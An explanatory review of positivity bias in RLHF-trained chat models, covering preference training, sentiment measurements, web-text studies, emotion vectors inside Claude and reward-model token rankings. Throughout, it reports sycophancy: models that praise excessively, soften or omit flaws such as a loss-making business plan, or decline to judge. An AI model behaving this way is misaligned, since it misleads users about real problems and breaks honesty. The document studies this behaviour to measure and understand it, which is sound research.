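# Positivity bias in aligned language models: whether they say too little that is negative, why, and how to tell

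## What counts as too positive, and how preference training works

Positivity bias in a language model is a tendency to make favourable statements more often, or unfavourable ones less often or more mildly, than the facts or some other standard would warrant. Researchers look for it mainly in chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because companies train these models partly on judgments of which answers people prefer. If people prefer good news, a model trained on those judgments may give them too much of it. Testing for this requires a careful definition of "too much".

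Suppose someone asks a chat model for its opinion of a plan for a meal-delivery business. The plan has a serious flaw, because each meal costs £9 to cook and deliver and customers pay £7. The model's answer can be too positive by leaving the flaw out, praising the menu and the market research without mentioning the price. It can also soften the flaw. "You may want to keep an eye on margins as you grow" is true, but it treats a loss on every order as a detail for later, although growth would only increase the loss. Or the model can avoid criticising the plan by replying that only the founder can judge the idea and offering help with the pitch. This kind of refusal contains no false praise, so it can't be detected by counting false statements. But if a model declines to judge only the bad plans, all the judgments it gives will be favourable.

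Positive skew covers all of these forms and means a shift towards favourable content relative to a stated reference point. The forms need separate names because a single test rarely catches them all. A researcher who only checks whether an answer mentions the flaw will miss softening, and one who only scores tone may miss an omission in a neutral reply. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how users react to flattering assistants, makes a similar distinction. Its soft-sycophantic persona had instructions to avoid direct criticism and to disagree very gently. Its hard-sycophantic persona had instructions to back the user's position, leave assumptions unchallenged and give way when the user pushed back. The personas clearly illustrate softening and withholding, but because researchers wrote these behaviours into a prompt, they don't show how often an ordinary assistant does either.

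Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear about themselves, their views or their work, overlaps with positive skew but is distinct from it. OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. The founder of the meal business has a stake in the answer, so praise for the plan may be sycophantic. But a model can also be too hopeful about a stranger's shop, or too gentle in summarising someone else's diary, when it isn't flattering the user. Sycophancy can also make an answer too harsh, as when a user calls a sound plan hopeless and the model goes along with it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreement with a user's false claim from exaggerated praise of the user, and separates both from genuine agreement, where the user is right.

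Removing toxic language is a separate aim from correcting a positivity bias. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, generated about 25% fewer toxic outputs than its predecessor GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Insults and threats are toxic, but "This plan loses £2 on every meal" is negative and polite, so a model could stop producing insults and still say it. Negative content also differs from grammatical negation. "The business will not fail" is good news even though it contains a "not", and "the business will fail" is bad news without one. A model that misunderstands "not" has a comprehension problem rather than a positivity bias.

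### From base model to chat model

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how a base model and a chat model complete an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, gives the name and his dates in office and stops. A base model also has no settled way of giving opinions. Given the meal-delivery plan, it might continue with another page of the plan, an investor's rejection letter or a rude forum comment, since all of these occur in the text it learned from.

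Post-training gives a model its manner, and the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues is still the usual way to explain it. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of how an assistant should answer, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. For each prompt in the next stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst. Each ranking yields a set of comparisons between a preferred and a rejected answer.

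The team used those pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The difference between two scores is the log odds that a labeler would choose the first answer over the second. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. The score combines everything that made labelers prefer an answer, whether accuracy, tidiness or kindness.

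In the last step, the model wrote answers to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Training on the score alone would favor even odd text that the reward model overrates, so the team subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the version trained on demonstrations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty a model may end up giving only a few high-scoring answers. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. When β is small, a slight difference in scores can change the model a lot.

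Rafailov and colleagues developed a shorter method with the same goal, direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the same kind of pairs but no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, and makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Because there is no standalone reward model to inspect, anyone looking for a skew in a DPO model must work from the model's probabilities before and after training.

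Current practice has more stages. Lambert describes instruction tuning on example answers, then preference tuning by RLHF or related methods, then reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. He says preference tuning largely affects style, and "warm" is one of his words for the answers it produces. In his example, a person panics the night before a presentation. One reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A second calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, then gives much the same advice. The warmer reply omits nothing negative, so an answer can be warm without being skewed towards the positive, though a labeler who rewards warmth may well reward positive skew too.

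The training algorithm does not itself favour positive answers; the effect depends on the preferences used to train the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, to a first approximation, training makes agreement with a user's belief more common if, among the answers the starting model would already write, those that agree have a higher average reward than those that do not. The same should hold for criticism, although the paper analyses only agreement. Training should make answers that mention the price problem less common if they score lower on average than answers that omit it, and more common if labelers value criticism of flaws. The InstructGPT project gives a small hint of how preferences could become skewed towards praise. Its labelers marked outputs for invented facts, violent content, harmful advice and several other faults, but the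 form had no box for undeserved praise, so they could register it only in a general quality rating from 1 to 7.

### Human language is no neutral yardstick

Human language leans positive, which complicates judging whether a model is too positive by comparing it with people. In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that people everywhere use positive words more often and in more varied ways than negative ones, but they had only small studies to support it. *Positivity of the English language* (Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues, 2011) found a clear positive lean among more than 10,000 of the most common English words. The same group later ran a broader test.

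Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, assembled 24 bodies of text in ten languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Brazilian Portuguese, Korean, Chinese, Russian, Indonesian and Arabic. The texts came from books, news, social media, the web, subtitles and song lyrics. Native speakers rated about 100,000 common words for how each made them feel, from 1 (most negative) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (most positive), with 50 ratings per word. In all 24 collections the median word scored above 5. Garcia and colleagues disputed a further claim, that the bias is about as strong for rare words as for common ones. *Reply to Garcia et al* (2015) responds that Garcia and colleagues' word list sampled rare words so unevenly that it represents no natural body of text. This dispute does not affect the medians. A more serious limit is that raters saw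 single words, outside any sentence. Dodds and colleagues also warn that many texts are not positive at all, and by their measure *Moby Dick* ends on a negative note.

People's judgments lean the other way, according to evidence that Rozin and Royzman collected in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001). People give more weight to bad things than to good ones of the same size, so losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. The effect is stronger when good and bad events are combined. Even if losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good, the two together may still leave a person feeling worse off. Rozin and Royzman also report that people have a richer vocabulary for bad qualities than for good ones. They reconcile this negativity bias with the Pollyanna findings using earlier work by Guido Peeters and his colleagues. Good events are common and bad ones are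 rare but urgent, so it is useful to expect good events while watching for bad ones.

Both tendencies could reach a chat model. The base model learns from text whose vocabulary leans positive. The labelers who compare answers are people, and *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001), a parallel review, concluded that bad feedback has more impact on people than good. One harsh sentence might therefore count against an answer more than several kind ones count for it. This is conjecture, since neither review concerns people who rate a machine's answers. The effect could also run the other way, because someone who dreads losing money has good reason to prefer the answer that mentions the £2.

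### Four reference points

Suppose a model reads 100 business plans and calls 20 of them weak, while human reviewers call 40 weak. The model is more lenient than the reviewers, but it is too positive only if more than 20 of the plans really are weak. If 30 are, the model has called ten too few weak and the reviewers ten too many. If 20 are, the model has the right number, though it may have picked the wrong plans, and the gap is due entirely to the reviewers' harshness. Comparing a model with people can show that their judgments differ, which is useful to know when the model will stand in for them, but it can't by itself show that the model is wrong.

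Human judges can come closer to a standard if they rate what a case deserves. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines excess praise as the praise in an answer minus the praise that the situation warrants. The warranted amount depends on how good the user's contribution is and how much one would expect of that user, so praise for adding 5 and 5 suits a child but not a mathematics professor. By this measure, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. For Claude, the share was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. However, how much praise is warranted is itself a matter of opinion. Two of the researchers agreed with each other fairly well (0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but two veteran schoolteachers agreed with the researchers less, at 0.45 on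 average. The measure also counts too little praise as zero excess, so it cannot detect answers that are too cold.

Real outcomes, where they exist, are the firmest reference point. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance actually happen. Suppose a model gives each of ten new restaurants a 70% chance of lasting a year, and five last. Its signed bias, the average of forecast minus outcome, is +20 percentage points, which indicates optimism because survival is the good outcome. If the forecasts were of bankruptcy, +20 would indicate pessimism. Measures that ignore the sign, such as the average size of the error, can't distinguish a model that is 20 points too optimistic from one that is 20 points too pessimistic. Many statements have no outcome to check them against, though, and a weak plan can succeed by luck. Even a proven bias doesn't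 show which part of training caused it.

A model's own answers can sometimes reveal an error before the outcome is known. If it gives the meal business a 70% chance of lasting the year and, in a fresh conversation, a 50% chance of closing within it, the two answers cannot both be right. Comparing them doesn't show which is wrong, and a model that is consistently too hopeful would pass this check. Results can also depend on how the questions are asked. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had models rate how it would feel to win or lose various sums. When each sum came in a separate prompt, eight of nine chat models gave gains a larger overall weight than equal losses. When two of the models rated all the sums in one prompt, the difference disappeared for one and reversed for the other.

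The remaining reference point is the base model. If a chat model is more positive than the base model it came from, something in post-training made it so. But the base model may also be too positive. In the same experiments, Llama 3.1 405B without any post-training also rated gains more strongly than losses, at about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it, whereas people in a comparable test rate the two about equally strongly. Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary because it comes from a single base model and an earlier set of data. A gap between the base and chat models also doesn't show that preference training caused it, because the model is trained on demonstrations first, and those can be cheerful too. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs the version of the model that was trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences.

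## The sentiment of generated text: Anthropic's 2022 assistant and the web of 2025

Anthropic made an early comparison of base and chat models in 2022, when its researchers were training an assistant with RLHF. Among many other things, they tested whether the training changed how the model wrote about different races and religions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the RLHF models wrote much more favourably about every group than plain language models did. The researchers were testing for prejudice, so they gave little space to the general rise in positivity.

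Bai and colleagues borrowed the format from earlier work on Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. Each prompt contained a short exchange in which a person asks an assistant to finish a sentence, and the assistant agrees and repeats the opening words, such as "The Atheist man was very". The model wrote the rest, and a sentiment classifier, a program that rates how favourable a text is, scored the result. Bai and colleagues plotted the scores in a chart without giving the numbers, and described the effect only as "much more positive". They found it harder to say whether the differences between groups had changed.

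The comparison comes closer to isolating preference training than one with InstructGPT would, because Anthropic skipped training on written demonstrations, which could have raised the scores if they were cheerful. Before RLHF the model went only through context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt stood at the start of every conversation. A cheerful prompt could still have raised the scores a little.

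The result is less surprising given the two sets of preferences Anthropic collected. For one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm, which included using toxic language, and marked the more harmful reply so that training could steer away from it. The second set was meant to remove replies such as hostile remarks about a religion. A rise in sentiment on these prompts is therefore close to what Anthropic intended, and is only weak evidence of whether the same model would have been too lenient about a bad business plan. Anthropic also trained models on the helpfulness preferences alone, and measuring the sentiment of their sentences would help to separate politeness about groups from a more general positive skew.

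### What a sentiment score measures

Bai and colleagues did not fully trust their sentiment classifier, a small, freely available model trained on sentences from film reviews. It scored one completion near zero, the bottom of its scale, for describing an atheist as "very skeptical and critical of religious dogma" and as someone who drew his values from reason and observation. "Skeptical" and "critical" usually go with a bad verdict in a film review, but in this description they are neutral, and possibly admiring. The team called the score questionable and thought that similar mistakes probably explained why atheists scored so low.

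That error made a text look more negative than it was. Other weaknesses matter more for positivity bias. Like any measure of tone, a classifier misses omissions. It can also confuse a grim subject with a hostile attitude and give a low score to a fair account of a famine. The score is often a probability, so 0.9 may mean that the text is very likely to be positive, rather than that it is very positive. In that case, a plain compliment can score as high as a rapturous one.

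Sentence completion is also a difficult way to compare plain and chat models, because RLHF narrows the range of text that a model writes and a prompt that suits a plain model may suit a chat model badly. In a separate test of gender bias, Bai and colleagues found that their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to finish "The CEO was a" with a gendered word such as "father". They had to redesign that test because the few remaining cases were mostly noise. Scores on another of their tests, which roughly measures how often a model uses a term for a group in a negative context, barely changed after RLHF, although the team suspected the test was too weak to show anything. Researchers who compare base and chat models on stated probabilities or survey answers avoid using sentiment classifiers.

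### Comparisons since 2022

Meta's *Code Llama* (2023), which introduced a family of models for programming, includes figures for a similar comparison. It gives sentiment scores for text that several models wrote about religious groups, using prompts from BOLD, a standard set of sentence openings. The scores can be negative or positive, and higher means more favourable. The table below averages them over the five groups.

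| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 34B | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Code Llama 34B | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Every model became more favourable, by between 0.23 and 0.33 on average, and among the Llama 2 models the score rose for each of the five groups at each size. This agrees with Anthropic's finding and measures the effect in another company's models. The evidence has the same two weaknesses, since developers want their models to be polite about religion, and the figures do not separate preference training from the other stages of post-training. The chat models could still write unfavourably. The smallest Llama 2 chat model's average scores for twelve political ideologies ranged from −0.19 to 0.75.

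Developers sometimes ask for positivity in the prompt. When Meta had people compare its chat model with rivals for *Llama 2* (2023), it put an instruction before each prompt asking for answers to be "socially unbiased and positive in nature", as well as honest and safe, and it gave ChatGPT the same instruction. When Meta removed the instruction from ChatGPT's prompts, its own model's win rate against ChatGPT rose from 36% to 44%. Raters had apparently preferred ChatGPT's answers with the instruction, though nobody tested which part of it made the difference. An instruction like this can make a model's tone more positive without any change to its training, so readers of a comparison that doesn't record the instruction may wrongly attribute the tone to training.

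The gap between models and people also varies by developer. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compares human text with text from three models, using VADER, a tool that scores short texts from −1 to 1 with a dictionary of rated words and a set of rules. Human sentences averaged 0.135. Google's Gemma and Llama were close to that, at 0.146 and 0.160, while GPT-4o averaged 0.260. A researcher who had tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that language models are about twice as positive as people.

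### Cheerful pages on the web

By 2025, chat models had written enough of the web for researchers to look for the effect there. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled new pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with at most one from any host, and kept the longest paragraph from each page if it was in English and had at least 100 words. Pangram v3, a commercial detector, classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from essentially none before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

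To measure sentiment, the team ran the first 500 characters of each text through a classifier trained on tweets, which returns a probability for each of three labels (negative, neutral and positive). The average positive score was 0.7042 for the AI-generated and AI-assisted sites and 0.3400 for the others. The study's best-known figure, that positive sentiment is 107% higher in AI text, is the difference between these scores (0.3642) as a percentage of 0.3400. It compares average probabilities, so it doesn't mean that an AI page makes twice as many cheerful statements, or that each statement is twice as cheerful.

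It is unclear whether the score is the average probability that the classifier gave to "positive" or the share of sites it labelled positive, which is the measure that Dolezal and colleagues define in their methods. On the second reading, about 70% of AI sites were positive, compared with 34% of human ones. The other human sites were not necessarily negative, because the classifier also has a neutral label. The study gives no matching figure for negative text, which is a serious gap when asking whether models say too little that is negative. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether AI pages contain less criticism than human pages or only less flat, factual prose.

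Percentages can also mislead here because they depend on the starting score. Post-training raised the average scores of Meta's Code Llama 13B and Llama 2 13B by almost the same amount, but Code Llama started lower, so its score tripled while Llama 2's rose by less than 80%. The difference of 0.36 is a better guide to the web result than the 107% figure.

A larger problem is that the two groups of sites may cover different subjects. A hairdresser's home page is usually more cheerful than a court judgment, whoever writes it. If hairdressers use chatbots more than courts do, AI pages will be more positive on average even if chatbots write exactly as people would. Dolezal and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. They attribute the difference to language models' sycophancy and excessive optimism, which is a reasonable guess, but their comparison cannot confirm it.

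Two later studies of where AI text appears make the worry more concrete, although neither measured sentiment. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated that about 24% contained AI text by August 2026. They ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them, and the share rose from 11.6% among the most prominent, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's pages, to 27.5% among the least prominent. The two lowest ranks, which account for almost four-fifths of the growth, include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor and a pizza restaurant. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study of English pages, found signs of AI in around one in ten .com pages sampled in 2026, but in only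 about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. AI text is therefore most common where people are selling something, or at least where small businesses describe themselves.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that months with more AI text had a larger share of positive pages, with a correlation of 0.56. This is evidence against the simplest version of this objection, in which the dog-walker used to write her own cheerful page and now has a chatbot write an equally cheerful one. That change would make AI pages look positive without making the web as a whole more positive. Chatbots might write more cheerfully than the people they replaced. They might also have made promotional pages so easy to produce that there are now more of them.

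The correlation cannot distinguish between these. The share of AI text grew between 2022 and 2025, so anything else that changed steadily over those years, including the kinds of page that the Archive collected, could produce a similar figure. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, a press account of the study, cautions that the study measures correlation, not causation.

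The detector could also add to the gap. Programs like Pangram recognise AI text by its style, and if an upbeat manner is part of that style, they will tend to flag cheerful human pages and miss gloomy AI ones. The AI group would then be more positive partly because of how the detector selected its sites. In the web team's tests, Pangram v3 made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but those tests used only 20 AI and 20 human samples for each range of lengths. Visokay and colleagues found that an open version of Pangram wrongly flagged human text on .com sites more often than a rival detector did, but they did not test v3, so this is only a reason for caution. Pangram v3 also failed to recognise text from two old OpenAI completion models, so the web study's findings apply to text in the chat style, not to machine-written text in general.

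A fairer test holds the kind of writing fixed. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) comes close by comparing English-language petitions from four countries before and after the platform added an AI writing tool. VADER scored each sentence, and the share of positive sentiment rose only modestly after the tool arrived. Most petitions complain about something, so an influx of restaurant pages can't explain the rise. If only some petitioners used the tool, the average understates its effect on those who did. However, a before-and-after comparison can also pick up other changes in what people petition about, and a petition with warmer language may make the same complaint just as firmly.

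Together with the laboratory results, this makes it likely that some of the web's recent rise in positive sentiment comes from the models. The petitions suggest that the 0.36 difference might be much smaller if researchers compared pages of the same kind, but how much smaller is unknown.

### Emotion representations inside Claude

All of these studies score finished text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked instead inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it writes, and found that post-training had moved it in what looks like the opposite direction. For each of 171 emotion words, the Anthropic team had the model write short stories in which a character felt that emotion, and recorded the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and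 subtracted the average over all emotions to get an emotion vector, a pattern that stands for an emotion such as "sad" or "enthusiastic". The closer the model's activations are to that pattern, the more strongly it represents the emotion at that point. The team does not claim that the model feels anything.

They then gave the same prompts, some neutral and some emotionally difficult, to the base model and the finished one. They took the measurement just before the reply, at the colon after "Assistant". After post-training, the vectors for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad were more active. Vectors for intense emotions were less active, both positive (playful, exuberant, enthusiastic) and negative (spiteful, obstinate). Sofroniew and colleagues describe the overall shift as towards lower valence (less positive) and lower arousal (less intense). The pattern of changes was nearly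 the same for neutral and difficult prompts (a correlation of 0.90), though the changes were somewhat larger for the difficult ones.

The replies they print moved the same way. One user said they had stopped seeing friends and family because only the AI understood them. The base model said it was honoured by the user's trust before it raised a concern, while the finished model raised the concern first and called the isolation a warning sign. When another user called the model basically perfect, the base model sounded flattered and modest, and the finished model replied that the praise wasn't accurate. So post-training does not make every model more cheerful on every subject. But these are a handful of examples, and the team chose some of them because the internal change was large. Nobody ran a sentiment classifier over a broad sample of replies from the two models.

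A gloomier representation also doesn't have to produce gloomier text. The vectors represent an emotion relevant to the conversation, which may be the user's. A model has to register sadness to console someone whose dog has died, but its reply may be warm. Earlier in the study, twelve emotional scenarios, from a break-in to a forgotten birthday, all activated the "loving" vector alongside any others. The measurement also covers a single moment, and the vectors track the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood. A reply can start from concern and end with encouragement. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a model trained not to express negative emotions might still represent them and learn to hide them.

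The model's emotion vectors still affect the text it writes. The team showed this by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model is writing. In one prompt, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained coincidence and suggested a test. With some of the "loving" vector added, it told the user that the gift was profound and asked what they would like to paint next. Across a larger set of conversations, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. Lower activity in the exuberant vectors may therefore mean less flattery if nothing else about the model changes, but post-training changes many other things, including how a representation turns into words.

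Even within one model, ratings and choices can differ. Marks and Vollberg found that models rated winning money as more intense than losing it, but this lean towards gains largely disappeared when the models chose between gambles and sure amounts. A single measurement of valence is therefore weak evidence about the others.

Anthropic's 2022 and 2026 results also start from different kinds of base model. On a question about being withdrawn from service, the base version of Sonnet 4.5 described itself as an assistant that Anthropic had created to be helpful, harmless and honest. A model trained on no chatbot text could hardly have written that, so the base model was probably imitating an assistant before any post-training. This becomes more likely with each new model as AI text spreads online. Visokay and colleagues point out that the web is a main source of training text and that older models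 increasingly shape the style of newer ones. If base models learn to imitate the cheerfulness of earlier chat models, the gap in positivity between base and chat models will shrink even though the chat models remain just as positive.

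## Reward models scored on every word they know

Studying a reward model gives a more direct view of preference training than comparing text from base and chat models. A reward model can score any answer, including answers that no chat model would write. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores to rank every possible one-word answer to a simple question.

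They took ten open reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a standard test for such models. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers had built each one from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. The team gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and supplied every token in its vocabulary as the answer, one at a time. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and Llama about 128,000, including emoji and fragments of computer code. The team then repeated this with "best thing ever" and "worst thing ever" in the question.

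A small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder", "hope" and "joy". A Llama-based model from the same developer put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. They differed more in their lowest scores, which the Gemma model gave to slurs, profanity and words for violence, and the Llama model gave mostly to fragments of code.

The team measured sentiment with two word lists. BING labels words as positive or negative, and AFINN scores them from −5 to 5. On both lists, positive words earned higher rewards as answers to "greatest thing ever". A step from a mildly to a strongly positive word also changed the reward more than an equal step between two negative words. Eight of the ten models showed this difference for "greatest" and nine for "best".

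For "worst thing ever", the pattern reversed and negative words earned the higher rewards. On average, the reward rose more steeply among negative words than it fell among positive ones, although only five of the ten models showed this difference in slope. These models reward answers that fit the question. If they simply rewarded cheerful words, "love" would score higher than "despair" whatever the question. The reversal counts against the simplest account of positivity bias, in which preference training adds a bonus to every favourable word.

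It doesn't rule out a subtler bias, because each of these questions determines whether the answer should be good or bad. A better test would leave both possibilities open. For example, researchers could give a reward model the meal-delivery plan and compare its scores for "promising" and "unprofitable" as one-word verdicts. A model could pass the "worst thing ever" test and still score the kinder verdict higher here.

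Christian and colleagues suggest that the way developers collect preferences may explain why the models discriminate better among positive words. Developers ask raters which of two answers is better, rather than which is worse. The two questions are logically equivalent, but people respond to them differently. In an older experiment, participants compared an exciting holiday with many attractions and drawbacks to a blander one with few of either. They tended to pick the exciting holiday both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would cancel. Raters looking for the better answer may likewise notice merits more than faults. The team did not test this by training a reward model on judgments of which answer is worse.

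### Answers that decline to judge

Longer answers hinted more strongly at a reluctance to be negative. Scoring every possible sentence isn't feasible, so the team used an automatic search that starts from some text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. They dropped the request for a single word and ran the search on the small Gemma-based model. For "What is the best thing ever?", a search that began with a row of x's ended in a garbled tribute to authentic love. For "What is the worst thing ever?", a similar search ended in a garbled statement that the matter is debated and can't be measured.

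Answers that called the question subjective scored well for both questions, but especially for "worst". The team thinks this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment, even where it would be appropriate. This resembles the assistant that won't judge a bad business plan and offers to help with the pitch. The evidence comes from only a handful of searches on one model, though, and a chat model would be unlikely to write the resulting answers because they aren't grammatical. Among single words, "depends" and "impossible" also scored well for both "best" and "worst", which suggests that the model scores noncommittal answers highly in general.

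The top answers to "worst" also scored lower than the top answers to "best", but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one question would leave those comparisons unchanged, so raters would not necessarily prefer an answer that scores 9 on one question to an answer that scores 7 on another.

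### Common words, bad things and the names of groups

The team found that the reward models tended to score common English words higher than rare ones. This held in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Dodds and colleagues found that common English words lean positive, so sentiment might explain the link. When the team controlled for sentiment, the link remained in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but it appeared in eight for "worst". Common words probably did well on "best" largely because they are positive, and their positivity probably lowered their scores on "worst", hiding part of the effect of frequency. The advantage that remains after controlling for sentiment probably comes from the underlying language model, and it could slightly favour positive wording even when the question is neutral.

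To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things taken from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. By January 2025 its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices. The team had the reward models score the same more than 7,000 items as the greatest thing, person or concept ever. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement averaged 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between one model and another.

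Agreement was 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. Both figures are low, and the website's users are not a representative sample. Users ranked the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. A reward model that is poor at ordering bad things might also be poor at telling a serious flaw from a minor one, and training with it would then do little to discourage softening. People ranked the universe first, while five of the ten models ranked unconditional love first. The models' highest-ranked items were mostly pleasant feelings and ideals such as hope and happiness, and the models ranked gravity, breathing and computers much lower than people did.

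The largest gaps included sexual content and the names of some groups of people. Users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. One Llama-based model scored terms for gay people among the lowest answers to "greatest thing ever". In searches for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" turned up for both "greatest" and "worst". A reward model that treated the word merely as something bad would give it a high score as an answer to "worst", so low scores on both questions suggest a penalty for mentioning the group at all.

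Christian and colleagues suspect that the cause is harmlessness data, the comparisons developers use to train models away from harmful replies. Names of minority groups often appear in abusive text, so they may be more common in rejected replies than in preferred ones. A reward model could then learn to penalise the name along with the abuse, as hate-speech detectors have done. The explanation is plausible, but developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm it. It is also compatible with the Anthropic experiment in which RLHF made sentences about every race and religion more favourable, because a reward model can score a polite sentence about a group highly and still give a low score to a reply that consists only of the group's name. Harmlessness data could therefore cause omission as well as politeness, if a model learns to avoid subjects it could have discussed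 fairly.

Some of what a reward model favours comes from the language model its developers started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked the same ten models 54 versions of the question, half about good things and half about bad ones. For good things, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. For bad things, the difference reversed. The team found the same difference in the Gemma and Llama models before any post-training. It also appeared in reward models the team trained on identical data, and was surprisingly durable as the amount of data grew.

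The follow-up measured achievement and relationships, so it doesn't show that reward models inherit positivity from their base models. If they do, a base model with a positivity bias could influence a chat model both as the starting point for training and through the reward model.

### How a small preference becomes a large skew

A reward model doesn't need a strong liking for kindness to make a chat model much less critical. The link between scores and raters' choices in InstructGPT's reward model is known as the Bradley–Terry model, and most reward models use it. For answers A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B), it is:

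P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose, as an invented example, that raters compare pairs of answers that are equally good except that one is kinder, and they choose the kinder one 52.5% of the time. That rate corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.1. What raters and users really prefer is a separate question.

RLHF then looks for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting β times the KL penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a solution that Rafailov and colleagues had already given:

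π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, and π*(y) is the probability after ideal training. ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The exponential comes from balancing reward against penalty. For each unit of probability moved from a critical answer to a kind one, the expected reward rises by the difference in their rewards, and the penalty rises by β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has already increased the ratio of kind to critical answers. Training stops helping when these two amounts are equal, which happens when the ratio has grown by a factor of exp(difference in reward/β).

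Suppose the starting model gives kind answers 60% of the time and critical ones 40%, and β is 0.05. The difference of 0.1 divided by 0.05 is 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4. The ratio of kind to critical answers therefore rises from 1.5 to about 11. The share of critical answers falls from 40% to about 8%, even though the raters were almost evenly split. The next table gives the result for other values of β, with everything else unchanged.

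| β | Critical answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 8% |
| 0.02 | 0.4% |

Shapira and colleagues' result about sycophancy indicates which way training will push a model. This formula also gives the size of the push, but only under the strong assumptions that training finds the best possible solution and that the model can represent it. Developers often stop training early, which leaves the model closer to where it started. The example also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly and that every kind answer scores 0.1 more than every critical one. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so applying the formula to a real model requires knowing both β and the scale of the rewards.

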